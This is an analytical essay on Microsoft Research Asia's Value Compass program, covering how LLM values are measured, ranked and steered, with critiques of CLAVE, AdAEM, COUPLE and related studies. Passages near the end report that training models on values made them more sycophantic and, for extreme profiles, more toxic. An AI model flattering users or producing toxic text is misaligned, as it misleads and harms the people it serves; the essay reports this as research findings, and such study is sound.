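A second model identifies the values in each open-ended reply. Yao, Yi and Xie (2024) found in *CLAVE* that large commercial models can handle varied wording but do worse with less familiar value systems, such as Schwartz's. A small model trained on human labels can learn the definitions of the values, but rewording the text may change its answer.

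CLAVE combines a large model with a small one. The large model reads the situation and the reply, and describes the relevant behavior in general terms. If a reply defends a patient's right to refuse an operation, for example, the description might be "advocating for personal choice and autonomy in life-affecting decisions". The system compares this with a pool of descriptions drawn from human-labeled examples, and substitutes the nearest one if it is similar enough. The small model then decides whether the description supports, opposes or is unrelated to a given value, in this case self-direction.

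This takes fewer than 100 labeled examples per value, so researchers can add a new list of values with little labeling. Yao and colleagues compared more than 12 automatic evaluators on over 13,000 labeled examples, including reworded texts and texts from other sources, and concluded that combining the large and small models gave the best balance. But the small model doesn't receive the original reply, so it can't correct the large model if that model misses irony or an important qualification. A hundred examples also can't represent how people in many cultures understand a word like "tradition".

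Research outside the program shows that a text's rating can depend on which model rates it. In *VALUEFLOW* (2026), several language models rated the same texts from −10 to 10 for how strongly they expressed a value, and one model rated some texts strongly negative while another rated them strongly positive. Ranking the texts against each other gave more consistent results and agreed better with human labels. *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (2026) found closer agreement, with an average correlation of 0.874 between GPT-4o's ratings and ten models' ratings of themselves, though the models may share the same mistakes.

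AdAEM compares models with each other instead of giving them absolute ratings. A model's score for a value is its win rate against the other models, calculated with TrueSkill, a system for ranking competitors. A high score for security therefore means that the model expressed security more than the other models did, and the score can change if it is compared with different models. AdAEM also counts every value that appears in a model's reasons, whichever side the model takes, so a reply that sets out both sides of an argument could get credit for nearly all the values involved.

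### Combining the scores

Yao and colleagues presented Value Compass Benchmarks at the computational linguistics conference ACL in July 2025. At publication it covered 33 models, including o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, which newer models have since overtaken. Visitors can see a ranking for each of the four value systems, compare models and read example replies that fit or go against a value.

By default, the platform ranks models by their average score across all the values in a system. That is reasonable for the safety list, where a higher score is better on every item. It makes less sense for Schwartz's values, because some of them conflict, such as power and universalism, and few people would want a model to score as high as possible on both.

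Users can choose and weight the values themselves, and the platform can combine the scores using rules from welfare economics that were developed to compare outcomes across a society. The choice of rule can change which model ranks highest. Suppose a user gives two values equal weight, and model A scores 80 and 40 on them while model B scores 60 and 58. Model A has the higher average, 60 to 59, but a rule that ranks models by their lowest score would put model B first.

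| Rule | Model A | Model B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 60 | 59 | A |
| Worst score (Rawlsian) | 40 | 58 | B |
| Geometric mean (Bernoulli-Nash) | 56.6 | 59.0 | B |

The Rawlsian rule, named after the philosopher John Rawls, uses only the lowest score. The geometric mean, here the square root of the two scores multiplied together, penalizes imbalance less severely. A school that wanted a model with no serious weakness might prefer B, while someone who cared mostly about the first value would give that value more weight and get A. All three rules assume that a point on one value is comparable to a point on another. But Yao and colleagues describe human values as "often incommensurable", meaning that they have no common scale, so the totals are best used to explore one's own priorities.

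The platform also compares models with countries by correlating each model's scores on Schwartz's values with each country's scores from large surveys, including the European Social Survey and the World Values Survey. Psychologists built Schwartz's theory for comparing cultures, so this is a natural use of it. However, the countries' scores come from questionnaires, which the program rejects as a measure of models, while the models' scores come from open-ended replies. Some of the apparent distance between a model and a country may therefore come from the difference in method.

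Yao and colleagues also acknowledge that usable data exist for only a small number of cultures. Accurate figures are especially hard to find for underrepresented cultures. The platform is therefore least informative for people in those cultures, who probably have the most reason to worry that a model's values differ from theirs.

Fifteen people tried the platform in a user study: six researchers in AI safety and alignment, five from other areas of AI and four from outside the field. They generally found it effective and more informative than ordinary safety tests. It scored 81.5 out of 100 on a standard usability scale, which Yao and colleagues say is better than 90 percent of applications. The study is good evidence that the site is easy to use, but little evidence that it scores models' values correctly, because the participants had no independent way of knowing those values.

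### Do the differences show anything about values?

The program's main claim for generated questions is that they reveal differences between models that fixed tests miss. Yao and colleagues tested this claim on o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini-2.0-Pro and Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, using Schwartz's values. The models' scores were very similar on a fixed test but clearly different on the generated questions.

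The informativeness term rewards the generator for finding questions on which the models differ, so some difference was almost certain to appear. Some differences may also be due to chance, since a question can seem divisive only because one model happened to give an unusual reply.

AdAEM's own comparison has the same weakness. The researchers selected the questions using disagreements among nine models, and then included at least three of those models, Mistral-Large, Llama-3.3-70B and GLM-4, in the comparison. It would be fairer to select the questions with one group of models and compare a different group. At least seven of the 16 models in AdAEM's full benchmark were not used to select the questions, and separate results for those models would be more convincing.

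Duan and colleagues offer evidence of validity beyond the differences between models. In their main experiment, they instructed o3-mini to favor a particular value and then ran the test again. The score for that value rose by 31 percent, scores for related values rose by 17 percent, and scores for values that conflict with it in Schwartz's theory fell by 58 percent. If the test measured nothing, the scores would not have moved in the predicted directions, so the result shows that AdAEM can detect a value when a model is instructed to express it strongly. The differences between models without such instructions are probably subtler, and the experiment doesn't show that AdAEM measures those correctly.

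The researchers also divided the questions into five parts, which gave consistent results (a Cronbach's alpha of 0.90, where 1 is the maximum), so the scores are less likely to depend on a few odd questions. The selection could still be biased, since all five parts came from the same search. Social scientists rated the questions 31.6 percent better than general human-written ones at bringing out differences in values, which was the purpose of the search.

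Finally, the researchers asked o3-mini and Llama-3.1-8B a new question about progressive teaching in primary schools. The models took different sides, consistent with their scores of 98.8 and 49.1 for tradition. One question is weak evidence, as it was in the platform's similar example about teaching, but the approach is right. If Duan and colleagues correctly predicted the replies to several hundred ordinary requests, that would be stronger evidence for AdAEM than any further increase in the differences between models.

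*Value Portrait* (2025) addresses validity differently, with items drawn from real exchanges between users and models. The researchers measured people's values and had them rate how closely each response matched their own thoughts. They kept an item only if these ratings correlated at least 0.3 with the value it was supposed to measure, so each item has a demonstrated link to a value, at least in people. The models then rate the same responses for similarity to their "own thoughts", so the test again depends on how models describe themselves. Combining the two approaches seems promising, by choosing items for their link to human values and collecting open-ended replies instead of ratings.

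### The Global AI Values Challenge

In 2026 Microsoft Research Asia also began asking people for moral dilemmas, through its *Global AI Value Challenge* (2026). The challenge was open from May to August to researchers and practitioners worldwide, and the lab particularly welcomed people from the humanities and social sciences. Participants submitted a realistic dilemma, their own answer and a justification. The lab offered 200 or 500 yuan for each accepted submission and planned to compile the accepted ones into a dataset for alignment research.

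In the review, AI models first tried to answer each question, and only those they could not answer correctly went forward. Experts in fields such as psychology, philosophy and computer science then judged each submission's difficulty, originality and logic, and the quality of its justification.

The word "correctly" is hard to reconcile with the program's view that values are plural. In the lab's own example of a dilemma, honesty conflicts with kindness. If the contributor favors honesty and the models favor kindness, the models may have failed, or they may have a different and equally defensible priority. The first stage also favors unusual opinions, because models are less likely to give an eccentric answer. On its website for the *Global AI Values Challenge*, the lab asks for cases where AI can't give a reasonable answer that fits "the universal values and morality", which assumes even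 more agreement about values.

The rule can reasonably be defended, because people who disagree about the best answer to a dilemma can still agree that some answers are bad, for example because they ignore a child's safety or misunderstand what the person is asking. The experts in the second stage can also reject a submission whose answer is merely eccentric. But the published criteria don't require them to ask whether people from another culture would accept the answer, and a single approved answer per question would bring back the answer key that the program criticized in earlier tests. The lab could avoid this by having several experts from different countries answer each accepted question independently, and publishing all their answers. Researchers could then mark a model right or wrong where the experts agreed, and check whether it recognized the considerations on each side where they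 disagreed.

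## How the program would align models with chosen values

Measuring a model's values answers only the first of the Value Compass project's three questions. According to Microsoft, the other two are what values AI should adopt and how to align it with human values that differ between cultures and change over time. Every alignment method needs a target, so alignment depends on the choice of values.

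### Why aim at basic values

*From Instructions to Intrinsic Human Values* (Yao, Yi and colleagues, 2023) sorts the goals of earlier alignment work into three levels. The most basic is following instructions. Developers show a model many tasks with correct outputs until it can do new tasks on request. The next is matching human preferences. People compare pairs of answers, and developers train a second model to predict their choices, then train the first model to get high scores from the second. The most advanced is human values, which the survey defines as a measure of what is good or bad, and of what ought to be done, for "the whole human collective".

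Suppose a user asks for a letter pressing an elderly aunt to lend money. A model that only follows instructions writes the letter. One trained on preferences responds in the way people liked in similar cases, perhaps by writing the letter in a warmer tone. A model aligned with values should consider the aunt's interests as well as the user's.

The survey criticizes preferences because they come without reasons. Raters are biased and contradict each other, and a model that learns only from their choices may treat two similar questions differently. A written principle supplies the reason, but people still have to interpret it. In one well-known project that aimed for "helpful" and "harmless" answers, the raters applied their own understanding of those words, so some of the inconsistency remained.

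Principles can take the form of short slogans, social norms or a psychological theory of basic values, and the program favors the last. It argues that lists of specific risks, such as toxic language or leaked personal data, cover only the harms someone has already thought of, while a few basic values lie behind many different harms. For example, a model that gives security little weight might reveal a password or help someone disable a fire alarm, and raising that weight should help with both. Psychologists have also defined these values and know how to measure them, so developers can set a target and check whether a model has reached it.

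The claim that basic values lie behind many harms is the one that most needs evidence. In 2023 Yao and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet investigated how basic values relate to the risks of large models. The claim is also incomplete, because harm can come from ignorance as well as bad priorities. A model that puts benevolence above everything can still recommend a dangerous dose of a drug. One value can also support opposite actions. For example, security is a reason both to encrypt private messages and to let the police read them. Developers would therefore still need a list of risks, like the one on the program's own benchmark platform.

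### An answer as a point in a space of values

*Value FULCRA*, which the program's researchers presented at the computational linguistics conference NAACL in 2024, describes a method for aligning models with chosen values. It treats each of Schwartz's ten values as one dimension of a space. An evaluator scores a model's answer on each dimension, and the ten scores determine the answer's position in the space. The developer picks a target position, and training favors answers closer to it.

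*Counterfactual Reasoning for Steerable Pluralistic Value Alignment of Large Language Models* (Guo, Yao and colleagues, 2025) illustrates distance from a target with the question of whether to expand public surveillance. The target is 5 out of 5 for security and 4 for universalism. The first answer, that cameras may improve safety but raise questions about privacy, scores 4 and 3, one point below the target on each value. The second answer, that openness and diversity are important but safety must always come first, scores 5 and 4, which matches the target.

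The first answer already put security ahead of universalism, as the target required. After that, the wording mostly just became more forceful. A method that rewards high scores may therefore teach a model to sound more certain than its user is, since a person can care a lot about safety and still be undecided about cameras.

The value space makes the target explicit as ten numbers that anyone can read and object to, which is an advantage over training on preferences. Unusual targets are hard to reach because training needs examples of answers near the target, and as Guo and colleagues point out, data for some combinations of values are scarce.

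### Values that depend on one another

Guo and colleagues, four of whom work at Microsoft Research Asia or interned there, also object that earlier methods treat values as separate and equally important. Two people who care about the same values may disagree about whether to ban cosmetic surgery for minors because they rank those values differently. A person who puts self-direction first may oppose a ban, while one who puts security first may support it.

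The researchers' method, COUPLE, takes a list of values, each with a priority from 1 to 5. The answer's score on each value should be close to that value's priority, and the scores should rank the values in the same order. The researchers describe the process with a structural causal model, a diagram of which things influence which. Values produce "concepts", which are short statements such as "reflect important school traditions", and concepts produce the final wording. Other influences, such as tone and style, enter the diagram separately.

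COUPLE works in three steps, which the researchers illustrate with the question of whether a school should abandon uniforms:

1. **Attribution.** The model answers that uniforms preserve tradition and foster discipline. An evaluator extracts the concepts in this answer and infers the priorities behind it: 5 for tradition and 1 for self-direction.
2. **Intervention.** If these priorities are too far from the target, the system replaces them with the target's, here 5 for self-direction and 4 for hedonism.
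3. **Prediction.** The system works out which concepts the new priorities would have produced, such as expressing one's identity and wearing comfortable clothes. It then writes a new answer around them, with comfort as "a bonus" and freedom as the main concern.

In symbols, the new concepts are

$$C_v=\arg\max_{C}\;P\big(C \mid do(V=v),\,q,\,(v'\to C_r)\big)$$

Here $q$ is the question, $v$ is the target and $v'$ is the set of priorities inferred from the first answer, whose concepts are $C_r$. The expression $do(V=v)$ means forcing the values to the target, instead of looking for cases where they happened to match it. The formula describes a counterfactual, namely what this same answer would have been if its values had been different. The system also receives information about which values support or oppose each other and how important each one is.

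In this form of COUPLE, a language model carries out every step in response to prompts. The method does not estimate from data how strongly a value affects an answer, so its causal model is closer to a plan for organizing the prompts than to a tested account of how values cause behavior. The prompts also do not change the underlying model, which returns to its usual priorities without them.

For one test, the researchers turned 396 arguments on public issues into questions and set 15 target profiles, ten from countries and five from groups of people. The correlation below measures how closely the order of values in the answers matched the target, where 1 is a perfect match.

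| Method | GPT-4.1-mini: error | GPT-4.1-mini: correlation | DeepSeek-R1: error | DeepSeek-R1: correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 3.79 | 0.15 | 2.75 | 0.30 |
| Naming a country to imitate | 2.57 | 0.47 | 2.32 | 0.53 |
| Listing the target priorities | 2.18 | 0.62 | 1.72 | 0.71 |
| Tree of Thought (drafting and selecting) | 1.98 | 0.75 | 1.75 | 0.70 |
| COUPLE | 1.43 | 0.78 | 1.08 | 0.80 |

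The paper defines the error as the average difference per value, but it reports an error of 5.49 for one profile. That can't be an average, because two scores between 1 and 5 differ by at most 4. The figures are presumably totals over the values relevant to each question, which number at most five. If so, DeepSeek-R1 with COUPLE missed the target by a total of about one point across those values.

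Giving a model the list of priorities accounts for much of the improvement. COUPLE adds to it, but the comparison favors COUPLE because the automatic judge uses the same scoring method as COUPLE's first step, though with a different language model. COUPLE can therefore score its draft much as the judge will and revise it, which a model given only the list can't do. Human judges are a better test. Three annotators with a background in psychology compared COUPLE's answers with those of two rival methods, 200 pairs for each. Against one rival, they preferred COUPLE's answer in 64 percent of pairs and the rival's in 10 percent. Against the other, they preferred COUPLE's in 44 percent and the rival's in 18 percent. The rest were ties.

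The counterfactual step may matter less than the title suggests. When the researchers had GPT-4.1-mini write a new answer from the value structure without revising the old one, the error rose only from 1.43 to 1.55 and the correlation stayed at 0.78. Removing the value structure raised the error more, to 1.87. With DeepSeek-R1, both steps clearly helped.

Small models followed the procedure less well, so Guo and colleagues used a stronger model to write examples and trained the small ones on them, which does change the models. Llama-3.1-8B reached a correlation of 0.58 after training on examples that included the intermediate reasoning, compared with 0.40 when it had only the list of priorities. Reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and is rewarded for good ones, might do better still. Zhang, McKeown and Muresan (2025) compared several ways of getting a model to adopt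 a given perspective in *Exploring Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Steerable Pluralistic Alignment*. Reinforcement learning with answers that a program could check beat both prompting and training on written explanations, and it needed relatively few examples.

### Fitting a country's values

Ten of the target profiles came from surveys in different countries that used Schwartz's questionnaire, so the experiment also tests cultural alignment. With DeepSeek-R1, the correlations for five of the countries were as follows.

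| Country | No steering | Naming the country | Listing its priorities | COUPLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| United Kingdom | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.74 | 0.91 |
| India | 0.35 | 0.44 | 0.83 | 0.89 |
| United States | 0.24 | 0.33 | 0.63 | 0.87 |
| China | −0.07 | 0.07 | 0.65 | 0.71 |

DeepSeek-R1 is a Chinese model, yet its ordinary answers matched South Korea's priorities well and China's not at all. A model's country of origin is evidently a poor guide to whose values it expresses. Telling the model to answer as someone from China hardly helped, but giving it the numbers for China's priorities did. Since the model could follow those priorities once it had them, the problem was its mistaken idea of what they are. But the survey relies on people's descriptions of themselves, so it may be less accurate than the model's idea of Chinese priorities.

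COUPLE had its lowest correlation for China, out of ten countries, with all three large models. With o3-mini the correlation was 0.39, compared with 0.48 from simply listing the priorities. The two small models trained on COUPLE's examples reached 0.14 and 0.28 for China. Reporting only the average across countries would hide these results, even though China has more people than several of the countries where the method works well have combined.

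An earlier method, CultureLLM, which Xie helped to develop, trains a separate model for each country on examples derived from the World Values Survey. In Guo and colleagues' test, it raised the average correlation for Llama-3.1-8B from 0.32 to 0.36, while training on COUPLE's examples raised it to 0.58. However, COUPLE's examples were written to match the profiles used in the test, while CultureLLM learned from a different survey. On Schwartz's questionnaire, which the researchers used as a further check, training on COUPLE's examples cut Llama's error from 0.29 to 0.16 but Qwen's only from 0.125 to 0.119.

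A country's profile is also an average. An Indian user whose priorities differ from it may be worse off with a model tuned to India than with one that prompts for the user's own preferences. Guo and colleagues' method could use an individual's profile instead, which would avoid the problem if people were willing to supply one.

### Which values to choose

None of these methods determines which target is right, so the project studies that question separately. *Towards Better Value Principles for Large Language Model Alignment*, an ACL 2025 paper from the project, is about evaluating and improving the principles that developers give to models. Microsoft describes the aim as finding which values "best reduce harm and enhance user satisfaction".

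That criterion is practical because researchers can test models against it without first settling any deep question in ethics. If a model with one set of priorities gives more dangerous advice than a model with another, and users like it no better, developers have a good reason to reject the first set.

But the criterion already contains value judgments. People disagree about what counts as harm. One person may consider mockery of a religion harmful, while another sees more harm in suppressing that mockery. Deciding which harms to count, and how heavily, therefore involves some choice between tradition and self-direction. The two halves of the criterion can also conflict, since some users would be most satisfied by help in harming others. The criterion also provides no way to compare a small benefit to many users with a serious harm to a few people who never use the model.

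User satisfaction is a doubtful guide to choosing a model's values, even when nobody but the user is affected. In *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behavior*, an ACL 2026 paper, the researchers trained models on examples expressing each of 15 values. Every value made the models more validating and sycophantic, and made their language more human-like. People tend to like agreement, so a developer who picks values by user satisfaction could end up selecting for flattery.

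The program's aims have also shifted. The 2023 survey refers to the welfare of all humanity, while Guo and colleagues try to match whatever priorities a user or country has. These goals diverge when a user cares mainly about power. One answer is to let people choose freely within limits that protect others, but setting those limits then involves much of the moral judgment, and they need a justification that people with different values could accept. The list of values people choose from can also bias their choice. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) warns that a fixed list may overrepresent some cultures, and recommends that researchers report which framework they target and try alternatives. Schwartz's list is based on unusually broad cross-cultural research, which reduces this risk but does not remove it.

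### Harm from matching a person's values

The program has itself published evidence that aligning a model with a person's values can make it more dangerous. Choi, Lee and colleagues (2025) worked on *Unintended Harms of Value-Aligned LLMs* with Yi, Yao, Xie and JinYeong Bak, the program's partner at Sungkyunkwan University. They trained versions of Llama-2 7B to match 154 value profiles. Fourteen were extreme profiles that gave great weight to one value or one group of related values and none to the rest. The other 140 belonged to real people in the European Social Survey, ten for each extreme.

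During training, the model first learned to produce arguments that fit the profile, then to rate its agreement with statements about values. The researchers compared the results with models that had learned other tasks, and with one that only received the profile in its prompt. They gave each model some openings likely to draw out toxic text, and others about groups that often face prejudice.

| Training | Toxicity probability | Negative text about groups |
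|---|---|---|
| None | 17.0% | 7.6% |
| Following instructions (Alpaca) | 4.9% | 15.9% |
| Following instructions (Dolly) | 5.9% | 15.5% |
| Correcting grammar | 5.2% | 11.7% |
| Summarizing dialogues | 17.6% | 22.4% |
| None, values in the prompt | 17.7% | 16.3% |
| Matching a value profile | 30.9% | 18.5% |

Toxicity nearly doubled on average in the models trained on values. The training arguments do not obviously explain the increase, since only five of more than 8,000 scored above 50 percent for toxicity and none scored above 70 percent. The increase in negative text is weaker evidence of an effect specific to training on values, because negative text increased after every kind of training, and most after training on dialogue summaries.

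Two features of the design limit what can be concluded from the toxicity figure. Choi and colleagues picked the real people because their profiles were closest to the extremes, so the average is weak evidence about a model aligned with an ordinary person. Also, none of the comparison models was trained on the same arguments regardless of their values. Training a model to argue about divisive issues may itself make it less restrained, whatever values it argues for. Describing the values in a prompt without training the model barely raised toxicity, which supports this explanation. But prompting also matched the profile less closely, so the smaller effect could simply reflect weaker alignment.

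To see how particular values relate to particular harms, the researchers used 1,030 harmful requests from two collections, sorted into categories such as hate speech and terrorism. GPT-4o judged the replies. The researchers found significant correlations between values and harms, which they consider consistent with psychological research on people. In one such study, people who placed more value on power and stimulation were more inclined to violence, while those who placed more value on universalism and security were less inclined to it.

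To reduce a given risk, the researchers tried telling a model to disregard the values associated with it. Harmful behavior fell significantly, even though the prompt never asked the model to be safe, and it also fell in models without value training. This is some of the best support for the program's claim that basic values lie behind specific harms, since changing the values reduced the harm. However, an instruction to ignore the value of power might also work as a hint that the user wants a well-behaved answer. Telling the model to ignore an unrelated value, such as tradition, would help separate the two explanations.

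The remedy also limits pluralism. A user who ranks power highly would get a model that ignores power whenever the subject is risky. That is probably the right result, but it puts the developer's idea of harm ahead of the user's values.

*How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behavior* found that training on positive values made models safer. This is compatible with Choi and colleagues' results, because their profiles include people and artificial extremes that value power or pleasure far more than other people's welfare. Whether value alignment helps or harms seems to depend heavily on the values, which makes it harder to justify leaving the choice of values to the user.

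### Changing one value may change others

In Schwartz's theory, values form a system, so changing one should also change related values. The 2026 study of 15 values found that training a model in one value also brought out related values and sometimes contrasting ones. *Disentangling Consensus and Value-Specific Representations for Controllable Pluralistic Value Alignment of LLMs* describes a similar problem for developers who train a separate expert model for each value and then merge them. Real training examples usually express several values at once, so the experts resemble each other, and adjusting one expert's share of the merged model can shift other values too.

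Chen and Shen (2026), in *Value Alignment Tax*, tried to put a number on such side effects. They had four models judge actions in everyday scenarios before and after an attempt to strengthen security or weaken power, stimulation or hedonism. For each pair of values they calculated how closely the two shifted together across the scenarios. They combined these correlations, which form the matrix $R$, into a "tax":

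$$\text{nVAT}=\frac{\lVert R\rVert_F}{\sqrt{|V|}}$$

The numerator is the square root of the sum of all the squared correlations, and $|V|$ is the number of values, ten. A higher tax means the values are more strongly correlated.

Chen and Shen conclude that similar gains on the target value can come with quite different taxes, but their results support this only weakly. With prompts, the tax stayed between 0.09 and 0.15. As written, the formula can't give less than 1, because every value correlates perfectly with itself, so they presumably left those correlations out. If so, a tax of 0.12 means a typical correlation of about 0.04 between two different values, which is close to none. The tax was also 0.13 both when Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite moved strongly in the intended direction on hedonism and when GPT-4o-mini moved in the wrong direction on stimulation.

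Their results show that models respond unevenly to steering. On a scale from −1 to 1, prompts against hedonism shifted Gemini by 0.65 to 0.83 and GPT-4o-mini by only 0.02 to 0.06. *VALUEFLOW*, a study of ten models, found unevenness within models too. When models were asked for values at specified strengths, they did not respond equally in both directions. When they were asked for several values at once, a strong value tended to dominate the others.

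COUPLE's use of relations between values is a sensible response to this problem, but Guo and colleagues' main test could miss part of the problem. They set targets for only the values most relevant to each question, at most five, so an unwanted change in any other value would not count against the method.
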